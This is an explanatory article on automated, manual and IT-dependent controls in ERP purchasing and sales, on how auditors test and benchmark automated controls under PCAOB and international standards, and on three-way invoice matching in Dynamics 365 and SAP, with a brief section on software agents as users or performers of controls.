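# Automated and manual controls in enterprise resource planning systems, and what they do when the user is a software agent

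## How companies use automated and manual controls when they buy and sell

An enterprise resource planning (ERP) system is software that keeps a company's purchasing, sales, stock and accounts in one shared set of records. SAP, Oracle, Microsoft and Odoo all sell one. When a warehouse clerk enters a delivery, the system raises the stock figure and marks the goods as received on the purchase order, and the accounts department can see both changes. Accountants "post" a transaction when they record it in the accounts so that it takes effect. Because one entry can change many records, a mistake or fraud can affect them all, so companies add checks, which accountants call controls, at various points in the process. Some controls are automated, meaning the software applies a fixed rule, while others are manual, meaning a person reviews something and decides whether to let it through.

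### One purchase and one sale

Suppose a factory needs 200 tires at $50 each. SAP's *Exploring the Procure-to-Pay Process* describes the usual steps: the buyer makes an internal request to buy (the purchase requisition), chooses a supplier, issues a purchase order, receives the goods, checks the invoice, and pays.

Purchase requests depend mostly on people. An employee decides that the factory needs 200 tires, for example, and a manager agrees. The software can require the manager's approval. *Internal control over financial reporting* (2025), a handbook the audit firm KPMG wrote for company management, gives the example of a check that prevents anyone from posting or paying an expenditure before it is approved. That check establishes that someone with the right access approved the expenditure, but the manager still has to judge whether the factory needs the tires.

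A buyer then chooses the supplier and enters the order. The order is the standard for later checks, so if the buyer agrees to an inflated price, an invoice at that price will match the order.

When the tires arrive, receiving staff check the quantity, quality and order number and tell the supplier about any discrepancies, according to a member's post on the SAP community blog. Because the clerk enters the receipt with reference to the order, the clerk can compare the delivery with what the company ordered, as SAP's *Outlining a General Procurement Process* points out. The software can display the 200 tires on the order, but it cannot check how many arrived. If 190 arrive and the clerk types 200, the system records 200.

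A clerk then enters the invoice, also with reference to the order, and the software can alert the clerk when the price or quantity differs from the order. Many companies also have the system perform a three-way match, which compares the invoice with the order and the record of goods received. In KPMG's version of this control, management sets a tolerance (the largest difference the check accepts), the system flags anything beyond it, and a person investigates before the company records the invoice. The last step is payment, and access rights often restrict who may release it. In KPMG's example, which comes from insurance, only a claims payment supervisor may approve claim payments between $10,000 and $25,000.

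In a sale, a customer places an order electronically and the ERP system captures it. In KPMG's description, the system then adds the new order to what the customer already owes and compares the total with the customer's credit limit. If a customer with a $50,000 limit owes $42,000 and orders another $10,000 of goods, the total is $2,000 over the limit, so the system stops processing the order and a person follows up.

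If the order clears, warehouse staff pick and ship the goods, and their confirmation becomes the company's record that the goods have left. The software multiplies quantities by prices to produce the invoice. When the customer pays, the software applies the payment to their account. It also produces an aging report, a list of unpaid amounts grouped by due date. Someone in the credit department reads the report and decides which customers to chase for payment and how much the company should expect to lose.

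### Three types of control

An automated application control is a check that the software runs on each transaction by a fixed rule, without human involvement. The credit check on the $52,000 customer is an example. KPMG notes that such a control runs the same way every time until someone overrides it or changes the program logic, including the tables and files the program uses.

A manual control is a check a person performs, such as the receiving clerk's count of the tires or the manager's approval of the request. KPMG suggests manual controls for large, unusual or one-off transactions and for errors that are hard to define in advance, and automated controls for high volumes of routine transactions where an error is easy to define. It also warns that people can bypass, ignore or override manual controls more easily, and that they make simple mistakes. Automated controls carry risks too. The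 Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, tells auditors in *Auditing Standard No. 12* (since renumbered) to consider the risk that a company relies on programs that process data wrongly, or that process wrong data. A faulty rule can do more damage than a clerk who misreads one invoice, because it repeats its error on every invoice it processes.

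An IT-dependent manual control is a human check that relies on a report or screen the system produces, such as a credit manager's review of the aging report. If the program that builds the report leaves out one subsidiary's invoices, the manager can read every line carefully and still miss them.

Sources use different terms for this third type. *FISCAM* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office's manual for auditing information system controls, uses "user controls" for checks by people interacting with information systems, and covers them if their effectiveness depends on the system's processing. Thomson Reuters' *Column Heading Questions*, which explains the fields of an audit form, uses "IT dependent" for automated checks as well as reviews of computer-generated reports. KPMG rejects the hybrid type, holding that a manual control has no automated component and that what looks like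 one control is two, with different objectives. The difference is mostly in how controls are counted, but KPMG's approach has the practical advantage of making management ask separately whether the report is right. KPMG treats the human check as deficient if nobody has dealt with that question.

Controls also differ in when they act. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for audits of a company's internal control over financial reporting, defines preventive controls as those that aim to prevent errors or fraud that could misstate the accounts. The credit check does this when it stops an order. Detective controls aim to find errors or fraud that have already occurred, as when someone reviews the month's expenditures to check whether each was approved.

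### Blocks, warnings and the settings behind them

A hard block rejects or holds a transaction, and the user who entered it cannot release it, whereas a warning is a message the user can dismiss before continuing. The two can look alike on a list of controls, and they may be two settings of the same check.

Microsoft's *Set up Accounts payable invoice matching validation*, a guide for administrators of its Dynamics 365 software, describes two ways to handle an invoice whose discrepancies exceed the tolerance. An administrator can require approval before anyone posts the invoice, or can choose "Allow with warning", which marks the discrepancy with an icon and lets the clerk post the invoice anyway. Microsoft recommends the warning for companies that route invoices through a separate approval workflow, so that nobody has to approve the same invoice twice. The warning setting alone is therefore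 not strong evidence that a company's controls are weak, since the invoice may still need approval in that workflow. An administrator can also turn off automatic updating of the match status, in which case the software skips the matching during data entry and the clerk sees the result only after updating the status by hand. Microsoft advises against this unless data entry is running slowly.

Whether a hold is a hard block depends on what the user is allowed to do. The sales clerk cannot get past the stopped sales order, but the credit manager can raise the limit or release the order. Similarly, a clerk who enters an invoice and also has the right to approve it can clear the approval hold with one more click.

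People in finance often describe a check of this sort as "hard-coded", and part of it is. Microsoft gives a formula for the net amount of an invoice line (unit price times quantity, plus charges, minus discounts), and its instructions describe no setting that alters the formula. The software also rejects a negative price tolerance and prevents anyone from deleting the company's default tolerance record. Changing rules like these means changing the program's code, which the customer may be unable to do. The PCAOB mentions software vendors that give customers no access to the source code, which makes the chance of a program change remote.

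Much of the rest is configuration, the settings that switch a check on and fix its tolerances and severity. In Dynamics 365 an administrator turns invoice matching on or off with a checkbox. Another field sets whether matching is required and whether it compares the invoice with the order alone or also with the goods receipt. A further field sets the tolerance. At 5 percent, the system flags an invoice against a $100 order once it exceeds $105. A matching policy for one item from one supplier overrides the policy for the item, which overrides the policy for the supplier, which overrides the company default. So an administrator could leave the company-wide policy at three-way matching and, if overrides are allowed, set a single supplier to two-way matching, which drops the comparison with goods received. The company-wide page would not show this exception.

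An automated control also depends on the data it reads. A credit check with sound code and settings will approve almost any order from a customer whose limit somebody has raised from $50,000 to $5 million. In AS 2201, the PCAOB gives the similar example of an interest income calculation that depends on the integrity of a rate table, and its Auditing Standard No. 12 lists unauthorized changes to master files (the standing records on customers, suppliers and prices) among the risks auditors should understand.

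### General controls and segregation of duties

An automated check is only as reliable as the company's control over the people who can change its rule, settings or data. Companies exercise that control through IT general controls, which govern who can access systems, who can change programs and settings, and how the company runs its systems. Examples from AUASB (2021), the Australian auditing standard-setter, include controls over access by administrators and other powerful users, periodic reviews of who still needs access, and a process for designing, testing and releasing program changes.

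An administrator could switch matching off on Friday evening, post an invoice for tires that never came, and switch it back on ten minutes later. The matching control would have followed its settings throughout, and a test on Monday would show it working. A rule that administrators may not post invoices, or that a second person must authorize any change to the matching settings, could stop the invoice. A log of changes that somebody reads might catch it afterwards. KPMG accordingly holds that a company cannot rely on an automated control without effective general controls over the technology beneath it, even though it does not expect general controls to stop a misstatement directly. GAO similarly warns that without configuration management, somebody may leave out or turn off a security feature, by accident or on purpose.

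Segregation of duties means dividing a transaction's steps so that no one person or account can complete it alone. GAO says the work of one person or group then serves as a check on the work of another. Automated checks such as the three-way match depend on this division. The match compares an order, a receipt and an invoice, and it is useful because three different people made them: the buyer, the receiving clerk and an outside supplier. If one account can create suppliers, enter orders, confirm receipts and enter invoices, its holder can make up three documents that agree exactly, and the software will approve them.

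The credit check has the same weakness. KPMG's remedy is to let only the credit department change credit limits, and to bar it from creating or shipping sales orders. For program changes, AUASB's examples include having one person make the change and another move it into live use. The PCAOB warns that IT staff may gain more access than their work requires, which breaks down this separation of duties.

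The software enforces much of this through access rights, which are a kind of automated control. Whoever administers those rights is unusually powerful, because they can grant one account both halves of a divided task and take them back later. Dividing duties on paper does not always work either. KPMG describes an accounting associate who reviews all journal entries, including their own supervisor's, and judges the control badly designed because the associate could hardly challenge a supervisor. AS 2201 states that collusion or management override can defeat internal control, and that smaller companies, with few accounting staff, may need substitutes for segregation of duties.

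### Software agents

A software agent is a program built on an AI model that chooses and carries out its own steps in other software. Older office bots repeat a script, such as copying the same fields from emails into the same form, while an agent given the tire request might compare suppliers, write the order and follow up on a late delivery. An agent can have two different roles in a company's controls. In the first, it enters transactions, and the controls check its orders and invoices like any other user's, provided that its route into the system passes through those controls. In the second, it performs a control, such as deciding whether to accept an invoice for 200 tires when the receipt shows 190. KPMG recognizes both uses, and its examples of the second include AI that resolves exceptions without human involvement. If an agent in the first role types 2,000 tires instead of 200, the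 manager who approves the order or a match against the goods received may still catch the error. If an agent in the second role approves the wrong invoice, the control has failed, and only another control can catch the error. A company that lets one agent account both enter invoices and clear their discrepancies has given up segregation of duties for those invoices, much as if it had given both jobs to one clerk.

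## Why auditors may test an automated control only once

Many US-listed companies receive two opinions from their auditor each year, one on their accounts and one on their internal control over financial reporting. For the second, the auditor looks for material weaknesses, which are faults that leave a reasonable possibility that a large error in the accounts would go uncaught. To find them, the auditor selects the most important controls and tests whether each one works. AS 2201, the PCAOB standard for this audit, does not specify how many tests to perform.

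Instead, paragraph .46 bases the amount of evidence an auditor needs on the risk of each control, meaning how likely the control is to fail and how likely a failure would be to amount to a material weakness. Paragraph .47 lists ten factors that affect this risk, including the size of the errors the control should stop, the account's history of errors, how much judgment the control involves, and whether a person or a program performs it. The PCAOB writes that an automated control would "generally be expected to be lower risk" if the relevant IT general controls are effective. The other nine factors still apply, so a program that matches the company's largest purchases may need more testing than a clerk's check of petty cash.

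The PCAOB does not guarantee that one test is enough. The phrase "test of one" comes from practitioners, including the Protiviti consultants Toshkoff and Sacramone in their article *Develop an Effective SAP Automated Controls Benchmarking Strategy*. The argument for testing a control only once depends on the difference between how people and programs fail.

### What a clean sample says about a manual control

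Suppose a manager at a factory must review every purchase request above $5,000, and the factory makes 4,000 such requests a year. An auditor picks 25 at random and finds that the manager reviewed all of them. The auditor still has to judge how many of the other 3,975 the manager might have skipped.

If the manager skips a share p of all requests, the chance that one randomly chosen request shows a proper review is 1 − p, and the chance that all 25 do is (1 − p)^25. A manager who skips 5 percent of requests would still produce a clean sample of 25 about 28 percent of the time, so a clean sample cannot rule out a 5 percent failure rate with much confidence. To find the rate it can rule out, the auditor chooses a confidence level C and looks for the p at which a clean sample would have a probability of only 1 − C. For n items, that gives

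p = 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n)

If all 25 items are clean, the upper bound on the rate of skipped reviews is about 8.8 percent at 90 percent confidence. On 4,000 requests, that is up to about 350 skipped reviews. To get the bound under 5 percent at 95 percent confidence, the auditor needs 59 clean items.

| Items tested, all clean | Upper bound at 90% confidence | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
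| 1 | 90% | 95% |
| 25 | 8.8% | 11.3% |
| 59 | 3.8% | 4.95% |
| 299 | 0.8% | 1.0% |

As the first row shows, one properly reviewed request is consistent with a manager who skips most reviews, so auditors don't test a manual control only once. The last row shows why they rarely try to prove that people perform a control almost perfectly, since halving the bound takes roughly twice as many items.

If the auditor finds one skipped review among the 25, the upper bound on the rate of skipped reviews, at 90 percent confidence, rises from 8.8 to about 14.7 percent. The PCAOB does not treat this as automatic failure, because it accepts that a control can be effective without operating perfectly. It tells the auditor to consider how the deviation affects the risk associated with the control and the evidence still needed.

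The formula also assumes that the auditor chose the items at random and that each review had the same chance of going wrong, but people's lapses often cluster. If the manager's deputy approved everything unread during two weeks in August, a sample from March would miss the problem. The PCAOB notes that testing over a longer period gives more evidence, and in Auditing Standard No. 12 it tells auditors who plan to rely on manual controls to test how consistently staff apply them.

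Even a single item is harder to test when a person performs the control. AS 2201 ranks the types of test by the evidence they usually give. From weakest to strongest, they are asking staff (never enough alone), watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. The auditor can inspect a record that the manager clicked "approve", but the manager may have clicked without reading. To perform the review again, the auditor has to judge whether the factory needed the tires.

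The upper bound is for skipped reviews, not errors in the accounts. Most of the requests the manager never read were probably reasonable.

### One test for each condition

The sampling formula treats every item as a new chance to fail, but a fixed matching program gives the same answer whenever the invoice, the settings and the stored data are the same. The auditor therefore learns no more from running an identical invoice 25 times than from running it once. Different conditions can produce different answers, so the auditor needs to test each condition that matters. This reasoning would not apply as it stands to an AI model that can give different answers to the same invoice.

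Toshkoff and Sacramone describe back-end and front-end testing of SAP's three-way match. In back-end testing, the tester records the tolerances set in the configuration. In front-end testing, the tester acts as a user and enters some transactions that should pass and others that should trigger the tolerance. So the "test of one" includes at least two tests, one on each side of the limit.

The number of tests an automated invoice match needs depends on how many relevant branches the program has. A match with twelve needs about twelve tests, whether the company processes 4,000 invoices a year or 4 million. With a 5 percent price tolerance and an order for $100, an invoice for $104 should pass and one for $106 should fail. An invoice for 200 tires should fail if the warehouse received 190. If a supplier is set to two-way matching, which doesn't check receipts, an invoice for undelivered tires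 will pass, and the tester will discover this only by reading the settings or trying that supplier. Credit notes and invoices in foreign currencies may follow other rules.

Reading the configuration and entering test transactions catch different mistakes. A tester who only reads the settings might see "5" and assume the system applies it to the whole invoice when the program applies it to each line. A tester who only enters transactions might not think to test the supplier with the exception. Results from a copy of the system apply to the company's system only if both have the same program, settings and data.

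A wrong rule in a program can let every overcharge through, whereas a careless clerk misses only some. Suppose suppliers send 40,000 invoices a year and 400 of them overcharge by 20 percent, or $200 on an average order of $1,000. A clerk who compares every invoice with the order but misses 5 percent of the discrepancies will let about 20 through, and the company will overpay by about $4,000. A program with a 5 percent tolerance will flag all 400. If an administrator typed 50 instead of 5, however, the program will pass all 400, and the company will overpay by $80,000.

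The repeated error is easier to find. One test invoice at 20 percent over the order price would expose it. An auditor who samples 25 of the clerk's invoices will most likely see no missed overcharge, since the clerk missed only 20 among 40,000. The repeated error is also easier to correct, because someone can search the records for every invoice between 5 and 50 percent over its order. The clerk's 20 misses share no feature to search for except the overcharge itself.

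The small test covers only the comparison. An auditor who also relies on people's decisions about flagged invoices has to sample those decisions, using the arithmetic above.

Auditors can sometimes avoid sampling. In the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), which sets out amendments on auditors' use of data analysis, the PCAOB reports that some auditors analyze every transaction in an account. An auditor could, for instance, recompute all 40,000 matches and compare the results with what the company paid. This removes the uncertainty of testing only 25 items but not errors in the underlying records, since a recomputed match will still agree with a false receipt. The amendments, which apply to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, therefore emphasize controls over information technology.

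### Carrying the test into later years

Auditors need a new sample of a manual control every year, because last year's clean sample is little evidence of how a new or busier manager will perform. For automated controls, paragraph .60 of AS 2201 allows a shortcut called benchmarking. The auditor tests the control thoroughly in one year, treats the result as a baseline, and in later years checks that the control has not changed. The PCAOB allows this because entirely automated application controls are "generally not subject to breakdowns due to human failure".

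The word "entirely" limits the shortcut to the program's own work, such as the comparison in a three-way match. When people review the program's output, auditors still need to test a new sample of those reviews each year.

Under paragraph .B29, the auditor may conclude that an automated control still works, without repeating the earlier tests of its operation, if two conditions are met. First, the general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations must be effective, and the auditor must continue to test them. Second, the auditor must verify that the automated control has not changed since the baseline.

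Computer operations belong on the list because a sound program can fail to run. If the match runs as an overnight job that crashes on the last night of the month, a batch of invoices may go unchecked even though nobody has changed the rule.

Testing automated controls only once can greatly reduce the auditor's work. For 40 automated controls with five conditions each, the auditor would run 200 tests in the first year and none of those in the next two. Forty manual controls with annual samples of 25 would require testing 3,000 items over the same three years. The auditor would still have to test the general controls behind the automated ones every year, but one set of general controls supports all 40.

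Those general controls are often manual, though. A person approves each program change, and a person reviews the list of administrators. If IT staff made 200 program changes in a year, and the auditor tested 25 and found them all properly approved, the upper bound on the rate of unapproved changes at 90 percent confidence is still 8.8 percent. That is about 17 changes, one of which could have altered the match. This is a good reason for the PCAOB to require direct evidence about the particular control as well as evidence about changes in general. The PCAOB lets the amount of direct evidence vary with the strength of the company's program change controls.

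Paragraph .B31 gives three factors that make a control more or less suitable for benchmarking:

- whether the auditor can match the control to a defined program within the application
- how stable the application is from one period to the next
- whether a reliable report of compilation dates is available for the programs in use

Compiling turns the code that programmers write into the form the computer runs, and the system records the date. If the program that performs the match was last compiled before the baseline test, nobody has replaced it since. A match that the company built from several scripts and rewrites every quarter would do badly on all three factors. Standard purchased software does well, particularly if the vendor gives customers no access to the source code.

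Compilation dates do not show whether a control's settings have changed. Toshkoff and Sacramone point out that SAP stores much of the configuration behind automated controls in tables. An administrator can therefore raise a tolerance from 5 to 50 percent without recompiling anything, and the compilation report would look the same. For controls that depend on settings, the auditor has to compare the settings with the baseline. A single comparison at the end of the year would miss an administrator who switched matching off for ten minutes, so the auditor also needs a full-year change log that the administrator cannot edit.

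The PCAOB's AS 2201 does not specify how long a baseline lasts, but Toshkoff and Sacramone call three years the generally accepted interval. In their account, the first year takes the most work. In the second and third, the company makes sure that the general controls work and then only monitors for configuration changes. They recommend a new baseline after significant configuration changes, and they say companies typically cannot benchmark controls in high-risk areas such as revenue. AS 2201 contains no such exclusion, but its risk factors also weigh against benchmarking in those areas. Protiviti sells SAP consulting, and the article presents benchmarking as a way to cut costs, so it probably understates the work needed in the later years. Monitoring configuration does not detect everything that can go wrong with an unchanged program.

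Benchmarking also conflicts somewhat with paragraph .61, under which auditors should vary their tests from year to year to make them unpredictable. If everyone at the company knows that the auditor will next test the match in three years, a dishonest administrator could take advantage of the schedule. An auditor could reduce this risk by re-testing a few benchmarked controls early, without announcing which.

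### How an unchanged program can stop working

One of the PCAOB's two examples of this problem is an interest calculation that reads its rates from a table. Suppose the company has lent $2 million at 6 percent and should record $120,000 of interest a year. If someone types 0.6 into the table, the program will record $12,000 and make the same mistake on every loan that uses that row, even though its multiplication is correct and it has not changed since the baseline. To rely on the control, the auditor also needs evidence about the table, either from comparing its rates with the loan contracts or from testing the controls over who may edit it.

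In the other example, the designer of a control assumed that a file would contain only positive amounts. The PCAOB says the control would stop being effective if negative amounts (credits) began to appear. Suppose the control holds any entry above $10,000 for review. It catches every large entry while all the amounts are positive. If the company then starts posting credits to the same file, a $50,000 credit appears as −50,000, and the control lets it through because −50,000 is less than 10,000.

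General controls would probably miss this, because nobody gained improper access, changed the program or edited a table, and the company may have had a good business reason to post credits there. The original tests would have missed it too, because the condition did not exist when the auditor set the baseline. Someone has to notice that the business has changed and ask whether the old rule still covers it. A similar problem could arise when a company starts buying in a new currency or paying suppliers in advance.

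This is why paragraph .B33 requires a new baseline after a while even if the program has not changed. In deciding when to re-test, the auditor considers the control's sensitivity to business changes, the strength of the company's IT controls, any changes to the programs that contain the control, other related tests and the consequences of an error. A rule that checks every payment would justify an earlier re-test than one that formats postcodes, because an undetected fault in it would do more harm.

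### The international standards

Outside the United States, many auditors follow the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which take a similar position. ISA 315 covers how the auditor learns about a company and identifies what could go wrong. In the Australian version, the AUASB says that IT generally helps a company "consistently apply predefined business rules" to large volumes of transactions and reduces the risk of people circumventing controls. The accompanying *Application and Other Explanatory Material* adds that automated controls over processing may in turn rely on general IT controls. AS 2201 includes the same dependence in its conditions for benchmarking.

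*ISA 330*, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard on how auditors respond to risks, requires more persuasive evidence the more the auditor relies on a control. It also requires evidence of how the company applied the control at relevant times during the period, how consistently, and by whom or by what means.

ISA 315 treats consistency as an expected advantage of IT, but ISA 330 requires the auditor to establish it. For a manual control, the auditor does this by examining enough approvals from enough months. For an automated control, the auditor can do much of this by showing that the same program ran all year with the same settings and data. A screenshot of the tolerance on December 31 would be weak evidence because it shows the setting on only one day.

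On August 5, 2026, the IAASB published proposed changes to ISA 330 and two related standards (IAASB, 2026), and it aims to issue final versions in the fourth quarter of 2027 (*Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027*, 2026). According to New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB), the proposals would refine the role of tests of controls and drop the rule that auditors must perform substantive procedures (direct checks of the recorded amounts) on every material class of transactions, however low the risk. If the IAASB adopts that change, auditors may depend more on controls in some low-risk areas, leaving fewer direct checks to catch errors that an automated control missed.

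### What company filings show

If this reasoning is right, companies that automate should report fewer serious control failures, and companies with poor IT controls should have more problems across their accounts. Researchers have tested both predictions using the control reports that companies file under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 US law behind these audits. The results mostly fit the predictions, but companies choose whether and when to automate, so the comparisons are hard to interpret.

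*Does automation improve financial reporting?* (Ashraf, 2024) gives the most detailed evidence. US-listed companies must disclose material changes to their internal controls in annual and quarterly reports. Ashraf searched these disclosures for words such as "machine learning", "process automation" and anything beginning with "automat", then read each match. He found 422 companies that had introduced automation. Quintana Energy Services, for example, reported in 2018 that a new automated process stopped the same person from both creating and posting journal entries. About half of the companies did not say which part of accounting they had automated. The rest most often automated expenses and payables (73 companies).

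The main sample has 25,604 firm-years (one company in one year) from 2009 to 2019. Auditors reported a material weakness in about 5 percent of them. In the raw data, companies that had automated were slightly more likely to have a weakness, with a correlation of 0.06. Ashraf attributes this mainly to both automation and reported weaknesses becoming more common over the decade. He therefore compared each company with itself before and after automation, controlling for year, size, losses, acquisitions, new IT systems and other characteristics. In that comparison, automation was associated with 61.8 percent lower odds of a material weakness. For a company with a 5 percent chance of a weakness, that would mean a chance of about 2 percent.

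Ashraf also matched automating companies with similar companies in the same industry and year that never automated, and followed both groups from two years before the change to two years after. Up to and including the year of automation, the automating companies were about 22 percentage points more likely to have a material weakness than their matches. Afterwards the gap shrank by about 17 points, to almost 5.

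That starting gap suggests that many of these companies automated while their controls had problems. A company with a material weakness is under pressure to fix it, and may hire accountants and rewrite its procedures in the same year as it buys software. Some of the improvement would probably have happened without the software. Ashraf's matching does not settle this, because the company characteristics he matched on did not include earlier material weaknesses. He reports that the result holds in a separate check aimed at this concern, and that automating one area, such as payables, went with fewer weaknesses in that area. The second finding rules out some explanations, such as a general improvement in management, but it does less to rule out the possibility that companies automate payables because that is where their problems are.

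Material weaknesses are also an imperfect outcome measure, because auditors decide whether a company has one and AS 2201 lets them test automated controls less. If they look less hard at these controls, they may report fewer weaknesses even if the controls are no better. Ashraf's results on restatements, where a company corrects accounts it has already published, partly address this problem. Automation went with a chance of restatement about 3 percentage points lower. Restatements also depend on somebody finding the error, but that can be someone other than the auditor who tested the control.

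Ashraf does find signs that oversight falls. Audit fees were about 5 percent higher in the first year after automation, then fell below their previous level around the third year. By the eleventh year they were an estimated 16 percent lower. Audit committees, the board members who oversee the accounts, met more often at first and less often later. When a company that had automated some years earlier disclosed a material weakness, its share price fell more than other companies' did, which Ashraf takes as a sign that the failures were more serious.

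The sizes of these later effects are uncertain because the model assumes a steady change each year, only companies that automated in 2008 could reach the eleventh year by 2019, and the share price analysis uses just 731 observations. Auditors who used benchmarking properly would also skip unnecessary work and charge less, so lower fees alone do not show complacency. The larger share price falls point towards complacency, although investors may just be more surprised when a company with automated controls fails.

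Ashraf's category of automation is broad because companies rarely say which technology they use. It includes both fixed rules and machine learning, so the study cannot show that controls eligible for benchmarking caused the improvement. He also had no data on what the companies spent.

*The Impact of Enterprise Resource Planning (ERP) Systems on the Effectiveness of Internal Controls* (Morris, 2011) tested software vendors' claim that the controls built into ERP systems would help companies comply with Sarbanes-Oxley. Morris compared the later control reports of companies that had installed ERP systems between 1994 and 2003 with those of a matched group without them. The ERP companies were less likely to report weaknesses, both in controls over individual accounts and in general controls that affect the whole company.

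The account-level result is what we would expect if three-way matches and credit checks work. The company-wide result is harder to attribute to built-in checks, because a matching rule does little to make a board more attentive. ERP systems may improve access control and reporting throughout a company, or well-run companies may have been more likely to buy an ERP system and finish installing it. A company that went bankrupt or left the stock market after a failed installation would not appear in the later reports.

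Neither study directly examines the PCAOB's condition that general controls be effective. Klamm and Watson (2009), in *SOX 404 Reported Internal Control Weaknesses*, come closer. They studied 490 companies that reported material weaknesses in the first year of compliance with Section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley, which requires reports on internal control, and classified each weakness as IT-related or not. Companies with IT-related weaknesses reported more material weaknesses and more misstatements than companies with only non-IT weaknesses. This fits the idea that a fault in the technology affects everything that depends on it.

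All 490 companies had already failed in some way, so the study cannot show how the likelihood of a misstatement differs between companies with poor IT controls and those with good ones. Size and complexity may also cause both more IT problems and more accounting errors. The review *IT Does Matter* reports that companies take longer to fix IT-related weaknesses than other kinds, and that IT-related weaknesses are associated with more restatements later and higher audit fees. KPMG names weak control over system administrators, including excessive privileges and poor segregation of duties, as a recurring theme in adverse assessments of internal control. These administrators could change a benchmarked control between tests.

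The magazine CFO counted 102 companies with reported IT weaknesses in fiscal 2004, or 3.6 percent of the larger listed companies in its data, and 41 in fiscal 2009, less than 1 percent. Some of that decline surely reflects companies fixing problems that the first audits exposed. But in 2007 the PCAOB adopted the current standard, which allows auditors to concentrate on the areas of highest risk. The count would also fall if auditors tested less or classified the same fault as less severe.

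## Three-way matching of orders, receipts and invoices

For a three-way match, Microsoft's Dynamics 365 makes up to three comparisons on each line of an invoice:

- quantity billed = quantity received (left out of a two-way match)
- unit price billed ≤ unit price ordered × (1 + unit price tolerance)
- total billed so far ≤ total ordered × (1 + line total tolerance)

Microsoft's *About Accounts payable invoice matching* documents an older version of the software, in which any difference in quantity counts as a discrepancy. The unit price is the line's net amount, after charges and discounts, divided by the quantity. By default, the price comparisons let a supplier bill less than the order price.

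The line total comparison is optional, and it matters most when one order produces several invoices. Microsoft's older documentation gives the example of an order for 1,000 USB drives at 10 each (10,000 in total). The company accepts a unit price up to 10 percent over the order and a line total up to 15 percent or 500 over, whichever is lower. The supplier bills 800 drives, then 100, then 200, all at 10.80. All three invoices pass the unit price check because 10.80 is below the limit of 11. After the second invoice, the running total is 9,720, still below the order total. The third brings it to 11,880, which is over the 10,500 limit, and the software flags it. By then the supplier has billed for 100 drives more than were ordered, and the first two invoices have already charged 720 more than agreed.

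### Two examples from Dynamics 365

Microsoft's *Three-way matching policies* describes two purchases by an invented company, Fabrikam. In one, Fabrikam orders five machines at 8,000 each, plus 3,000 for shipping and handling. A receiving worker records that five machines arrived. The supplier then bills 8,100 per machine and 4,000 for shipping.

Fabrikam accepts a unit price up to 8 percent over the order and a line total up to 15 percent over. The quantities match, and the unit price and the line total (40,500 against 40,000) are both 1.25 percent too high. The line therefore passes, and Fabrikam can post the invoice. It would still have passed if the supplier had charged as much as 8,640 per machine, or 3,200 more than agreed for the five.

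The shipping charge is a third higher than the order allowed, but the line comparisons do not detect this because the line's net amount of 40,500 excludes shipping. Including shipping would make no difference here, since the line would come to 44,500 against 43,000, which is 3.5 percent over and within both tolerances. It can matter on a cheaper purchase. In an example from the older documentation, a charge of 50 on a line worth about 220 raises the net unit price to 22.61 percent above the order, which exceeds a 10 percent tolerance.

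To catch the extra 1,000, Fabrikam needs charges matching, which compares the total for each type of charge on the invoice with the total for that type on the order. The shipping charge would fail at a tolerance of 25 percent, the figure in Microsoft's older example. An administrator has to switch on charges matching for the company and, at least in the older version, mark each type of charge for comparison.

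Invoice totals matching would also work. Microsoft describes it as comparing six totals, including charges, sales tax and the whole invoice. At a 5 percent tolerance, Fabrikam's whole invoice would pass because it is only 3.5 percent over, but the total for charges would fail. This check doesn't replace checking receipts, though. According to the older documentation, the system calculates the expected total from the order's prices and the invoice's own quantities, so an invoice for machines that never arrived would look correct.

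In the other example, Fabrikam's Malaysian division orders computers, mice and USB drives from one supplier. The division allows differences of up to 2 percent on unit prices and 10 percent on line totals. The goods arrive, but an interruption keeps the receiving worker from recording them before the invoice comes in.

| Item | Ordered | Billed | Type of match | Quantity | Unit price | Line total |
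|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2 at 2,500 | 2 at 2,500 | Three-way | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Wireless mouse | 2 at 40 | 2 at 41 | Three-way | Fails | Fails (2.5% over) | Passes |
| USB drive | 200 at 10 | 200 at 10.05 | Two-way | Not compared | Passes (0.5% over) | Passes |

The computers fail the match even though they have arrived and the supplier billed them correctly. The USB drives pass, and would have passed even if the box had been empty. The software also flags an overcharge of 2 on the mice but accepts one of 10 on the drives, because the tolerances are percentages. A company that cares more about the amount overcharged can set the line total tolerance as an amount, or as both an amount and a percentage.

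### What happens when a line fails

If Fabrikam requires approval for discrepancies, someone has to turn on the "Approve posting with matching discrepancies" switch before anyone can post the invoice. In the older version, according to Microsoft's *Resolve price totals invoice matching discrepancies*, the approver also enters a comment, which an auditor can read later. If Fabrikam doesn't require approval, the clerk can post the invoice despite the warnings on the computers and the mice, as long as it has no other errors.

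Instead of approving the invoice, the clerk can save it and wait for the receipt, match it to a different receipt, reduce the billed quantity to what arrived, or ask the supplier for a correction. Waiting is the sensible choice for the computer invoice.

SAP's standard approach is to let the company record the invoice but delay payment. SAP's *Entering Invoices with Variances* explains that an invoice that exceeds an upper tolerance limit produces a message, but the clerk can still post it. The software then blocks the whole invoice for payment, even if only one line is wrong. Someone must release it in a separate step before the company can pay it.

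An invoice priced below the lower tolerance limit triggers a message but no payment block. SAP's support note *PP Tolerance lower limit exceeded does not set payment block* explains that the block exists to prevent overpayment. A company that wants to block every overcharge can set the upper limit to zero.

SAP also takes monetary value into account when it checks some differences. The absolute limit on quantity applies to the value of the difference, so ten missing screws may pass where one missing machine would not. For invoices that arrive before the planned delivery date, SAP multiplies the amount by the number of days early. With a limit of 40,000, it would block an invoice for 10,000 entered five days early (50,000) but not one for 1,000 entered thirty days early (30,000).

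A payment block can stop a company from paying a wrong invoice, but it doesn't keep the error out of the accounts. Companies often value stock at a moving average price, which is the average cost of the units they hold. *Invoice Verification for SAP*, published by Espresso Tutorials, warns that a blocked invoice still changes this average. Suppose a company holds 20 units at 100 each, and a clerk mistakenly posts an invoice for 10 of them at 1,000 each. The extra 9,000 is added to the value of the stock, and the average rises from 100 to 550. The company hasn't paid the invoice, but its stock value is wrong until someone corrects the entry. SAP has a separate tolerance for large changes in the average price.

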